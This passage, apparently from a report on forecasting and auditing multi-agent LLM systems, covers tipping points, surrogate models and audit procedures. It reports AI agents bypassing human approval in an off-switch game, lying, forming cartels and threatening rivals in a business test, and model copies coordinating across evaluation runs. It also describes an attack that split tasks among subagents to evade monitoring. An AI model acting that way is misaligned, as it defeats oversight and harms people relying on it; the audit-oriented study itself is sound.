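Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The logic is the same as for v = tanh(bv), but the group is now described by 1,365 shares instead of one average. Two groups in which half the agents currently say "her" can develop differently if their memories differ, so an auditor who sees only current choices cannot apply the law.

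In some cases the equation has two stable states, one for each word. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. A large group follows the equation to the stable state whose basin it starts in, but chance can push a small group across the boundary into the other basin.

### When a few stuck agents move the rest

Two stable states also make tipping points possible. Take a large group with b = 1.5 that has settled at −0.86, and suppose a faulty configuration leaves a share p of the agents stuck on the first label. The average must now satisfy

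v = p + (1 − p) tanh(1.5v).

The average moves to −0.68 with 5% of the agents stuck and to −0.52 with 8%. With 10%, no negative solution remains, and the average jumps to +0.88. The critical mass is just under 9%. An operator watching the average would see it drift before the jump, but could not tell from the drift alone how close the jump was.

The critical mass in this example is the same in both directions because the labels are interchangeable. With actual conventions, it can differ greatly between directions. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a committed minority of 3% moved groups running on a DeepSeek model from one convention to another, but the reverse change required more than 63%. A mean-field model reproduced the thresholds found in simulations of large groups. Robustness therefore depends on both the current convention and the alternative, so a group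 that resists one alternative may easily adopt another.

### An update rule for agents with their own contacts

In most systems, each agent hears from only some of the others. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated about 10,000 communities in which agents received messages only from their contacts. Most had 32 agents and ran for eight rounds on one of four small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B. The agents chose between two answers to a maths problem, or agreed or disagreed with a political statement. Each had its own expertise or persona. The prompt presented each sender as someone the agent tended to agree with (a friendly link) or disagree with (an unfriendly link).

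El and colleagues describe the agents with a rule from the Ising model, a standard model of magnets. Let s_j be +1 or −1 depending on contact j's opinion, and let J_ij be +1 for a friendly link, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for no link. The chance that agent i holds opinion +1 in the next round is

1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h = b Σ_j J_ij s_j + g_i.

The sum is the social pressure from the agent's contacts. The bias g_i is the agent's own leaning on the question, which El and colleagues estimate from its persona and the question's wording. Suppose an agent has a bias of −0.4 and b is 0.5. Alone, it has a 40% chance of choosing +1. If two friendly contacts both hold +1, h becomes 0.6 and the chance rises to 65%. If the agent has no bias and the average of the whole group replaces its contacts, the rule gives the same S-shaped curve that De Marzo and colleagues measured.

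With a single b for both kinds of link, the rule predicted some models' behaviour barely better than chance, so El and colleagues gave friendly and unfriendly links separate strengths. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, the fitted rule showed unfriendly contacts weakly pulling an agent towards their own opinion. Hearing from a contact seems to have influenced agents more than being told to distrust it.

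Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a forecaster who always predicts "no change" would look accurate. El and colleagues therefore average the accuracy over four cases, in which agents stay at +1, stay at −1, switch to +1 or switch to −1. Predicting no change then scores exactly 50% for the next round. The table gives the range of scores across the models and question types, for questions and random networks not used to fit the rules.

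| What the forecast uses | Next round | Whole run, from the starting opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's previous opinion | 50% | 53–65% |
| The agent's bias | 45–60% | 45–60% |
| Its bias and the group average | 54–73% | 56–68% |
| Its bias and its contacts, with one strength for all links | 50–76% | 48–67% |
| Its bias and its contacts, with separate strengths | 75–86% | 61–77% |

The third row is the simplest form of mean-field theory. Knowing each agent's contacts considerably improves the forecast for the next round, but helps less over a whole run. On maths problems the advantage almost disappears for two of the models, at 68.4% against 68.3% for Gemma and 60.8% against 60.5% for Llama. For those groups, an observer who knew the biases and the average could forecast the run about as well as one who also had the full diagram of contacts.

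After fitting the rule to GPT-4o-mini agents on random networks, El and colleagues also applied it unchanged to two regular grids and a third kind of network with a different structure, where it scored 85–98% for the next round and 60–89% over whole runs. The approach also worked for a mixed group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scoring about 80% for the next round and just under 70% over whole runs. The use of small models is therefore not the main limitation of this result.

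With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, the initial majority weakened to a near-even split or reversed in up to 11–12% of groups. These figures probably overstate how often this happens on ordinary questions, because El and colleagues kept only the questions on which the agents' answers varied most.

They ran each community four times with the same personas, question and network, and the repeats often ended differently. No rule could have predicted every run, so they checked whether their rule predicted the right mix of outcomes. The predicted share of each type of outcome, such as a lasting majority or a reversal, was off by about 3 percentage points on average for maths and 5 for politics. The rule overestimated how many agents would keep switching sides, but these errors largely cancelled out at the level of the group. An operator with thousands of similar groups could use such a forecast directly,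 but for a single group it gives only the odds of each outcome.

The fitted rule also helps explain where groups end up. On maths problems, contacts with the correct answer had more influence than contacts with a wrong one, and majorities switched from wrong to correct more often than from correct to wrong. On political statements, groups drifted to the political right with three of the four models. A count of opinions would not reveal either tendency, because it treats every contact alike.

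El and colleagues fitted the strengths to opinion changes inside running groups, so their rule still requires watching a group first.

### Why the fraction of contacts is not enough

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) predicts the behavior of groups from tests of single agents. In its simulations, 1,000 agents decide whether to share a political post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. The central quantity is f(m, k), the chance that an agent shares the post at a single decision when m of the k accounts it follows have done so. Baumann and Starnini measured it by asking the small model mistral:7b 200 times for each combination of m and k. Because agents in their networks followed up to 155 accounts, this took about two million queries per post.

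An agent that declines gets another chance each time one more contact shares the post. By the time m contacts have shared it, the chance that the agent has too is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

If the chances at the first three decisions are 10%, 20% and 30%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

The next step is again to find a value that reproduces itself. Suppose, for a simpler case, that every agent has four contacts and shares the post as soon as two of them have. A share ρ of the agents start the process. Let q be the probability that the agent at the far end of a link has shared the post. That agent has three other contacts that could have persuaded it, and at least two of them have shared with probability 3q² − 2q³. In a large random network, q must therefore satisfy

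q = ρ + (1 − ρ)(3q² − 2q³).

We set q = 0 and apply the equation repeatedly. If 10% of the agents start, q settles at one sixth and the post reaches 22% of the group. If 12% start, q rises to 1 and the post reaches everyone. The tipping point is one ninth, or 11.1%.

Suppose we have tested only agents with four contacts and want a forecast for a network in which everyone has eight. Our test results fit equally well whether agents respond to the number of contacts that have shared or to the fraction. If they respond to the number, two of eight are enough, and the tipping point falls to 1.3%. If they respond to the fraction, it takes four of eight, and the tipping point rises to about 20%.

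The mistral agents' chance of sharing a post depended on both how many of their contacts had shared it and what fraction of their contacts that was. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the chance was at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had, it was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about 28–34% of their contacts had shared it. For agents with 152 contacts, this happened at about 8–12%.

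Baumann and Starnini then tested the effect of ignoring this and using one curve based on the fraction alone, averaged over every number of contacts that occurs in the network. One of their networks has a few hubs with very many contacts, while most agents have three to five. Only 11% of the agents have ten or more contacts, but they account for 94% of the average because so many different numbers of contacts occur among them. The average agent therefore looks far too easy to persuade. The fraction rule predicted that posts would spread through the whole network from almost no starting agents, but in the full simulations this took between 5.6% and 14.7% of the agents, depending on the post.

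Neither weighting each number of contacts according to how many agents have it nor using the response from the largest group measured removed the error. With that response, the predictions had every post spreading from the smallest start if agents responded to the fraction, and posts hardly spreading at all if they responded to the number.

The fraction rule can also miss a cascade entirely. On a sparse network, where agents have two contacts on average, a post supporting gun rights could spread from about 1.6% of the agents to 73%. The rule missed this cascade because the averaged curve gave an agent with three contacts a 45% chance of sharing the post after one of them had, when the actual chance was 82%.

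The fraction rule's error is zero when every agent has the same number of contacts, and it grows as the numbers become more unequal. But network statistics such as this inequality are not enough to correct the rule. On the same network, posts whose responses departed from a pure fraction rule by almost the same overall amount had errors that differed by a factor of about two.

This is because a cascade exposes agents to only some combinations of m and k. A mistake about how agents respond when 40 of their 100 contacts have shared a post does no harm if the post stops spreading before any agent reaches that point. A similar mistake about a combination that many agents face can make the prediction for the group wrong. Which combinations matter depends on how agents respond, so the diagram alone is not enough to identify them.

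Errors also grow near a tipping point. If each additional agent that shares a post leads, on average, to G more sharing it, the effect of a small error in the measured response is multiplied by 1 + G + G² + …, or 1/(1 − G). This is 2 when G is 0.5 and 20 when G is 0.95. Forecasting whether a post will spread at all therefore requires the most precise measurements.

With the full f(m, k), the theory predicted the simulations well, including the tipping points, although one post, and to a lesser extent another, spread slightly earlier than predicted. Baumann and Starnini point out that this agreement is expected, because their agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so f(m, k) described them completely. The forecast failed badly when it left out one variable, and that result is more informative.

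### Replacing each agent with a few parameters

For many systems, two million queries per question would cost too much. Itkin tested replacing each agent with a formula that has two to twelve parameters. Fitting the formula takes a few hundred to a few thousand queries, and a laptop can then simulate a group of any size. One test used EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households are language-model agents that decide each month whether to work and how much to spend.

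Whether such a surrogate works depends mainly on what the agents see. If every agent responds to the same figure for the whole population, such as the inflation rate, the surrogate's error comes from random variation between agents and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. With 100 times as many agents, the error is a tenth as large. If each community of agents sees its own version of the figure, with its own error, the surrogate's error falls only as the number of communities grows. Adding agents to existing communities does not help, because they share their community's error.

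A second problem occurs if agents respond nonlinearly and each misreads the figure differently. Suppose agents act only when a risk score exceeds 0.8, and the true score is 0.7. A surrogate that gives every agent the true score predicts that none will act. But if half the agents read 0.6 and half read 0.85, half will act, regardless of the group's size. Itkin derived a formula for the group size beyond which this kind of error stops shrinking. For DeepSeek agents in EconAgent, that size was about 25,000 for spending decisions, which were nearly linear, but only about 29 for decisions on whether to work.

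A simulation can also match an aggregate pattern without modelling individual behaviour realistically. EconAgent attracted attention for reproducing Okun's law, a relationship between unemployment and economic output. Itkin found that the relationship was even stronger when households made decisions by tossing a coin, because output in EconAgent follows almost directly from the number of people working. Like the total heat in Simon's insulated building, this aggregate was predictable for reasons unrelated to how the parts behaved.

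The relationship between unemployment and inflation was a better test because it did depend on the agents' decisions. The published correlation was −0.62. Surrogates fitted to one DeepSeek model gave about −0.67 when the prompt included an instruction to reason, but −0.43 without that instruction. Related models with the same reasoning prompt gave −0.78 and −0.84. A surrogate is therefore valid only for the model and prompt it was fitted to, and an operator who changes either needs to fit it again.

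Small errors can also build up over a long forecast. Suppose the surrogate adds an error of 0.01 in each round. If the system shrinks existing errors by 20% per round, the total never exceeds 0.05. If it enlarges them by 10% per round, the total could reach 0.57 after 20 rounds. Errors are likely to grow like this near a tipping point or the boundary between two basins, where nearby starting points move apart.

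### Memory, fixed contacts and independent choices

Mean-field theory usually assumes that an agent's contacts are like a random sample of the group. This assumption can fail when agents have memory and keep meeting the same partners. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed agents from the word-matching game on networks of up to 100,000 agents. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached consensus in groups of 1,000 or more where anyone could meet anyone, but they always did when each agent had four fixed partners. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners before every interaction, consensus disappeared again, although each agent still had four partners at a time.

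When agents have fixed partners, neighbours come to share a history, so an agent's surroundings can differ greatly from the group average. A theory that tracks only how many contacts each agent has can then give the wrong answer, but this was uncommon. Of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached consensus, 40 had the same usual winner on every type of network. The network had more effect on the critical mass. For most of the models, a smaller committed minority could overturn a convention on a network than in a group where anyone could meet anyone, so tests of fully mixed groups can overstate how robust a convention is.

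The theory also usually assumes that agents make their random choices independently, but the GPT-6 Sol agents that shared an identifier did not. A mean-field forecast based on their average participation rate would have been right on average across many groups but badly wrong about most individual groups. Testing agents one at a time, with a fresh identifier each time, would not reveal this dependence.

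In most of these studies the network stays the same throughout a run, but *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) fits a mean-field equation to agents that choose whom to link to. It compares the forecast with the average of 50 simulations, which is easier to predict than the single network an operator has.

### What to measure in agents that do long tasks

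An agent that repairs software for hours has different inputs and outputs from all these agents. In the sharing experiment, agents see a number of shares and produce another share, so the output of one decision is the kind of input the next one needs, which is why the equation for q can refer to itself. A software agent reads reports, code and test results, and produces more of them. A forecaster would first have to sort these outputs into types, such as "reports that the tests pass" or "asks for a review", and check that other agents respond similarly to everything within a type. If they don't, the types are too coarse.

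An experimenter would have to measure an agent's response in realistic situations. They could save the agent's state in the middle of a real task, including its memory, files and access to tools, and restart it many times with one thing changed, such as how many other agents report a fault, which agents report it, or whether they include evidence. For each version, the experimenter would record what the agent does, how long it takes, and what it leaves behind for others to read or use. Recording what it leaves behind would capture effects through shared files and servers, which a test limited to messages would miss.

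The number of situations to test grows quickly with an agent's memory. If two agents each say one of two words in every exchange, an agent that remembers up to five exchanges can have 1,365 different memories, and one that remembers up to ten can have about 1.4 million. Nobody could test every history of a long task, so the forecast depends on finding a short summary of the past that works nearly as well as the full history. In one encouraging measurement by Itkin, when DeepSeek agents updated an attitude, earlier interactions together had about half the weight of the current one, and only the most recent few mattered. But that task was simple, and past interactions may influence an agent for much longer if it keeps notes.

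The experimenter would also need to give several copies of an agent the same input to see how often they fail together, and to record how contacts between agents change during a run. Repeating one situation 200 times still leaves a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. If each repetition takes an hour, that requires 200 hours of agent time. It makes sense to use most of that time on situations that agents meet often and those close to a suspected tipping point.

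Baumann and Starnini suggest starting with one response for all agents, then using one for each persona, then one that depends on the agent's history. After each step, the forecaster compares the prediction with a full run of the group. The remaining gap measures how predictable a group of that design is, and the step at which the gap closes gives the simplest adequate description of an agent. For agents on long tasks, the gap might never close at a practical level of detail.

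## What near-decomposability allows an auditor to conclude

An auditor of a multi-agent system often has good evidence that each agent passed its safety tests and stays within its permissions. Only some properties of individual agents also hold for the group. If every agent writes in English, so does the group. But a limit on each payment doesn't limit the group's total spending unless something also limits the number of payments. Weak coupling lets an auditor study teams separately for a while, but this can miss failures in which each team's actions look acceptable on their own.

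### Permitted payments that break a shared cap

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe a customer who receives compensation from several service agents. Each payment is within the granting agent's limit, but together they exceed the company's cap per customer. The agents complete their task, so an auditor who checks only permissions and finished tasks finds nothing wrong.

Suppose a customer may receive at most $40 a quarter, and five agents may each pay $15 without asking anyone. If each pays once, the customer receives $75. Checking the agents one by one would be enough only if their limits couldn't add up to more than $40, for example if each could pay $8 once a quarter. Otherwise someone has to check the total.

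Ma and colleagues count a case as an interaction failure only if the record shows where the agents interacted, how the interaction contributed to the failure, which of the organisation's rules they broke, and which steps prove it. They list 13 risks in five families and built a simulated workplace to test one risk from each family.

| What the agents do | Failure tested | Runs with the failure | Other risks in the family |
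|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat actions that each have a local limit | Payments exceed the shared cap | 47 of 60 (78%) | Agents approve each other's requests; one agent keeps taking a shared resource |
| Review and sign off | A reviewer wrongly blames a vendor, as a powerful colleague suggested | 24 of 120 (20%) | A group overrules its expert minority |
| Hand over and record information | An email misstates whether a discount has been approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 (25%) | Evidence gets lost; one source counts as several |
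| Delegate to specialists | Restricted information reaches someone without permission to see it | 70 of 90 (78%) | Nobody takes responsibility for checking; agents misjudge who may decide |
| Route work by claimed ability | A contract bypasses the reviewer who has the relevant policy | 149 of 240 (62%) | Agents exaggerate their abilities to win work |

Each test used ten models. Four of the failures occurred with all ten models, and the false blame occurred with six. No model was the safest on every test. Ma and colleagues designed the workplaces to make these failures possible, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary companies. The results do show that the problem isn't limited to one developer's model.

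The strength of a link depended on which agents it connected. When an intern blamed the vendor, reviewers repeated the false claim in 1.7% of runs, compared with 20% when the same claim came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. A smaller experiment suggested that the power mattered rather than the title, but the evidence is weak because each condition had only 12 runs. The links also differed in how many errors they stopped. Later steps caught 60 of 96 errors about the discount before they reached the customer. In the delegation test, the agent between the specialist and the requester passed on 70 of 73 improper disclosures. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs.

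Ma and colleagues then had one AI agent diagnose each failure from the records, a second change the workflow and a third review the change. One repair sent the requester's permissions along with each delegated request. The original failure occurred in three of 100 new runs (20 for each test), all in the discount test. The delegation agents still answered the request in all 20 of their runs.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a small test on one model setup. Zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. New audits of the repaired workflows also reported 30 findings other than the failures the repairs had targeted. About half concerned related risks and most of the rest were operational failures, so repairing one link did not make the whole workflow sound.

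### Agents that would wait alone but not together

An auditor might also test whether one agent lets a human stop it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents that each have this property alone can lose it when they are together.

They call an agent corrigible if it would rather wait for human approval than act at once or switch itself off. In their model, the agent is unsure how valuable its action would be. The human knows the value but sometimes chooses wrongly. Waiting therefore protects against a harmful action, at the risk that the human blocks a good one. If the agent's belief about the value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratically the human chooses, the agent waits when

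|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

When σ and β both equal 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects a value above 0.5 is confident enough to act without asking.

In the example, each of two agents controls one advertising campaign. Each believes its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's is worth −0.48. If the other agent switches off, each expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so each is corrigible alone, but only by 0.01. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the joint value is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second.

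If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Agent 1 still does better by launching, since it now expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting. Both agents bypass the human, and this is the only pair of definite choices where neither agent would gain by changing alone. An agent that waited would let the human run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

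The other agent matters so much because sharing the budget reduces agent 1's uncertainty, which made it wait, much more than its expected gain. Once agent 2 has launched, agent 1's launch changes the joint value by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns. Agent 1 then expects a gain of 0.384, compared with 0.48 alone, but the variance of that gain is only 0.32, so the limit given by the formula falls from 0.5 to 0.16.

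If the values of the two actions simply add up, the other agent's contribution cancels out of every comparison. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents then remain corrigible together, however many there are. They call this case a knife-edge because a small interaction can break it. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would expect 0.55, which is above the limit, but an agent that expects 0.2 would expect only 0.35 and would still wait when the other acts. A weak interaction therefore changes the behaviour only of agents already close to their limit. An auditor who measures how strongly an agent prefers to wait, as well as whether it waits, can judge how strong an interaction would have to be to reverse that preference.

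The result proves that collective failure is possible, but doesn't estimate how often language-model agents fail in this way. The agents in the model choose at the same moment, can't communicate, and can override the human. An operator can prevent the override with software that requires approval before launching any campaign.

### A team that drops a constraint its members would keep

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared single language-model agents with teams running on the same model in 12 tasks where business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten tasks asked a consultancy for a proposal, such as how to make a regional bank more profitable, and came from cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two asked a software team to build a news recommender and a system that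 decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy, ethics scores measured how well a proposal followed Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to train the model's behaviour. Single agents scored 2.9 points higher on ethics on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of that gap arose because single agents refused more often, but 2.3 points remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical, scoring it 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

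The records suggest that this happened when a manager agent divided the work and agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did not consider who might be harmed. Some agents with a wider view raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the messages and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards against misinformation, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

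Dividing a problem along its weakest links can therefore leave out a constraint that belongs to no single part. The agents who projected the bank's revenue could do their job without knowing how it would choose its borrowers. Such a constraint has to be part of every relevant assignment, or someone has to check the final result against it.

Not all teams show the gap, and its size varies with the model and the task. With Opus 4.5, a later model that has also been superseded, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the hospital task, on a scale from 0 to 1, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT models showed a gap in only some scenarios. Shen and colleagues also tested 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and connections, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the arrangement. An auditor could not have predicted which teams would behave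 worse from the diagram or from tests of single agents.

### An audit derived from the theory

The following procedure is an inference from the Simon-Ando theorem and the experiments on agents. It is not established practice.

The auditor first maps the teams and the links between them. The map should include shared files, servers, accounts and prices, as well as messages, and should record which agents run on the same model. Logs can help with this. Ma and colleagues' diagnostic agent used a graph of who had interacted with whom to navigate the records. This reduced the text it had to read by 22%, and it still found the planted failure in all 44 records that contained one. The choice of auditor also matters. With the same reporting rules, Grok 4.20 Reasoning found only 18 of the 44.

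Next, the auditor disturbs one team, for example by inserting an error into its report, and compares the effects inside and outside the team. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists suitable disturbances, including missing subagents, delayed replies and tools that contradict each other. The disturbances should include messages that could reverse a decision, such as a false alarm.

Measuring a weak link takes many runs because its effect has to stand out from the ordinary variation between them. Suppose a team's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1. By a standard calculation, the auditor needs about 140 runs with the disturbance and 140 without it. Detecting a shift of 0.05 takes four times as many. An auditor who finds no effect in ten runs has learned little about whether the link is weak.

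The same runs show whether each team settles before the disturbance noticeably affects other teams. If a team doesn't, the auditor should merge it with the team it affects, or divide it, and measure again.

The auditor tests separately for common causes by giving the same input to agents that have no contact with each other, counting how often they make the same mistake, and converting the correlation into an effective number of independent agents. The auditor should also count how often all of them fail, and repeat the test after changing irrelevant details, such as a job number.

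The auditor then forecasts the aggregates on runs that were not used to build the forecast. The forecast should beat a simple rule, such as assuming next week will be like this week, and should include a range as well as an average. The aggregate also has to measure the relevant harm. For the service agents, that means the total paid to each customer, since the average payment can stay the same while more customers exceed the cap. If no failure occurs in 300 independent runs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

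Finally, the auditor repeats the tests after any change to the model, group size or channel. The effect of group size is hard to predict, since in the word-matching game it depended on the model and the words. A test also supports conclusions only up to the largest group it included. According to ScienceAlert, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still coordinate in groups of 1,000, the largest tested, so their limit is unknown.

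### How long a separate test of one team stays valid

Weak coupling gives the auditor a limited period in which one team's troubles hardly affect another. The symmetric four-agent example shows how to calculate it. Suppose something raises team A's average by 1, on whatever scale the auditor uses. The sum of the two averages then stays 1 higher, while the gap between them shrinks by 2% per round. After t rounds, team B's average has therefore moved by

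0.5 × (1 − 0.98^t).

If the auditor can tolerate a movement of 0.1, the horizon is about 11 rounds, when 0.98^t falls to 0.8. With a tolerance of 0.05, it is about five rounds. Since partners settle within about two rounds, each team behaves as a unit for most of the 11-round horizon.

How useful that period is depends on how long a round takes.

| Weight each team gives the other | Rounds until team B moves by 0.1 | One round every 5 seconds | One round an hour | One round a day |
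|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 5 seconds | 1 hour | 1 day |
| 1% | 11 | 55 seconds | 11 hours | 11 days |
| 0.1% | 111 | 9 minutes | 4.6 days | 16 weeks |

A committee that exchanges views once a day has 11 days to find a problem in one team before it matters much in the other, while software agents with the same weights have less than a minute. If a person reviews the agents once a day, over 17,000 rounds pass between reviews, and the teams reach a common value long before the next review. Simon's short-run proposition is still true, but it doesn't help the reviewer, who would need an automatic check that works within the short-run horizon.

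After the horizon, the auditor can still forecast the system, but only by including both teams' averages.

The calculation assumes a single shift in team A, which the teams then average between them. If a fault holds team A at the higher value, team B still moves by 0.1 after about 11 rounds, but it eventually moves by the full 1 instead of 0.5. A common cause, such as a model update, affects both teams without delay.

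False claims need a different calculation because agents copy them. In the earlier example of one weak link between two teams of five, the claim crossed with a probability of 0.0072 per round once the first team had settled, so the chance that it had crossed reached 10% after about 15 rounds. When it crosses, it can spread to most of the second team, so the auditor should set a limit on the probability of crossing rather than on the shift in the average.

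### Controls under one owner and under several

An audit of this kind requires access to every team. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government's industry department, sorts deployments by who can set rules for the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, set by agreement among themselves or by a platform such as a marketplace. Open environments have no central authority, and an organisation has to contain and verify each interaction.

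A deployment can change tier without any decision by its owner. If customers start using their own agents to contact a company's service agent, the company no longer governs the whole system. An auditor who maps only the company's agents will miss the change.

The Australian report examines four practices that work less well when many agents interact. Attribution, or finding out which agent or person caused an outcome, is difficult when the harm comes from several reasonable actions, as with the excess compensation. Authorisation fails if an agent without permission can ask a more privileged agent to act for it. Oversight is harder when agents work faster than people can review, or spread the reasons for a decision over many conversations. Evaluating agents one at a time misses behaviour that develops only after several rounds of interaction.

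For each failure, the report lists several controls for the organisation to choose from. It rates structured handoffs among the most valuable. In its example, a contractor asks an assistant for a flight to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent in plain prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the request came as a form with fields for departure airport and cabin class, the agent would see that both were empty and ask.

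An organisation that owns all the agents can also check permissions at each sensitive action, log the full chain of actions, and make sure that shutting down an orchestrator shuts down its subagents. It can cap how many decisions each human reviewer handles. It can test the reviewers by inserting outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

The report also suggests using different models, but one of its cases shows the limits of that approach. In mid-2025, agents running on models from several companies were organising an event in a public experiment called the AI Village. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude Sonnet agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched four days for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A record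 of who had created the file, and from what source, could have made the mistake easier to find.

When the agents belong to several owners, many controls move into contracts and shared infrastructure. Even a structured form can fail if the owners read it differently. In another of the report's examples, a buyer orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March and the supplier reads the same entry as 18 crates for 3 July. The owners therefore need common definitions. They also need logs that investigators can combine across companies and tests that include everyone's agents. Some controls have to be compulsory. Sellers profit when their agents keep prices high, so they have little reason to look for collusion unless the marketplace requires them to.

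These arrangements also limit what an auditor can conclude. An auditor hired by one company can't disturb another company's team without its consent, and may not learn when that company changes its model, so an estimate of the coupling between the two teams could go out of date unnoticed. Mistakes are also harder to undo, since a company can't cancel a deal or recall shared data without the other organisation's cooperation.

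Agents can also have a reason to act first when they have different owners. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose agents detect the same cyber threat. Each agent receives 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it receives 4 and the other receives 2. Waiting is best for an agent that expects the other to wait, but acting is best for one that expects the other to act. Testing either agent alone would show that it waits, but not what it expects its rival to do.

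Many current deployments are simpler than this. According to companies the Gradient Institute consulted, few organisations had deliberately connected agents across business functions by mid-2026. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time, which passed on the full context when it handed over a task, so an audit of such a system could be short.

### What developers and official evaluators test

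Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Anderson reported in late August 2026 that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. Apart from these, the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

In the Arena test, Claude agents lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both kinds of training out of Opus 4.8. But a test of competing sellers does not measure how far an error spreads between cooperating teams, or how behaviour changes with group size.

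Official evaluators have seen group behaviour without setting out to test for it. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Claude Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs, and had used accounts that other agents created. The rule that 300 runs without a failure show a failure rate below 1% assumes that the runs are independent. If agents in different runs can leave each other messages, 300 runs may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent runs.

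Monitoring agents individually can also miss an attack that is divided among them. In a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used Claude to split the work into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude subagents. Anderson notes that this got past Anthropic's monitoring and that, as far as he knows, all current monitoring methods examine the records of individual agents. A monitor would have to combine the records of several agents to see what the tasks accomplished together.

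### What it costs to restrict links

Weaker links make a system easier to audit, but they can make it less useful, and sometimes less safe. The service agents could keep to the shared $40 cap only by checking what the others had already paid, so cutting that link would make the cap harder to keep. The company could instead give each of the five agents its own $8 allowance. This guarantees the total without any communication, but no agent could then pay a customer $20 for a serious mistake. A shared ledger could block any payment that would take the total above $40. This keeps that flexibility and needs only one number from each agent.

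The experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that how much performance a company would lose by replacing a team of agents with a single agent depends on the model. With Opus 4.1, the consultancies scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Opus 4.5, the advantage was only 0.06. Changing who could email whom within the consultancies made little difference to their scores. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of architectures, however, agents with no links solved the fewest tasks.

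Slowing a link may disrupt work less than cutting it. If two teams each complete a round every five seconds but exchange messages only once an hour, with a weight of 1% at each exchange, the horizon grows from 55 seconds to about 11 hours, while each team still works at full speed. This suits teams that need each other's results a few times a day, but not teams that must agree on every step. The Australian report similarly proposes a compulsory delay in markets between an agent's decision and the trade, to give people and other agents time to respond.

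An operator can't settle the trade-off by testing when losses are rare but large. Suppose a link raises the share of tasks that agents complete from 40% to 45%, and each completed task is worth $100. The link then adds $5 per task. If it also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of a $100,000 loss, it costs $10 per task and isn't worth having. But an auditor would need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure to show that the chance is below 1 in 10,000. Limiting the size of the loss is usually easier, for example by keeping backups that no agent can delete. If that reduces the largest possible loss to $10,000, the same risk costs $1 per task, and the operator can keep the link.
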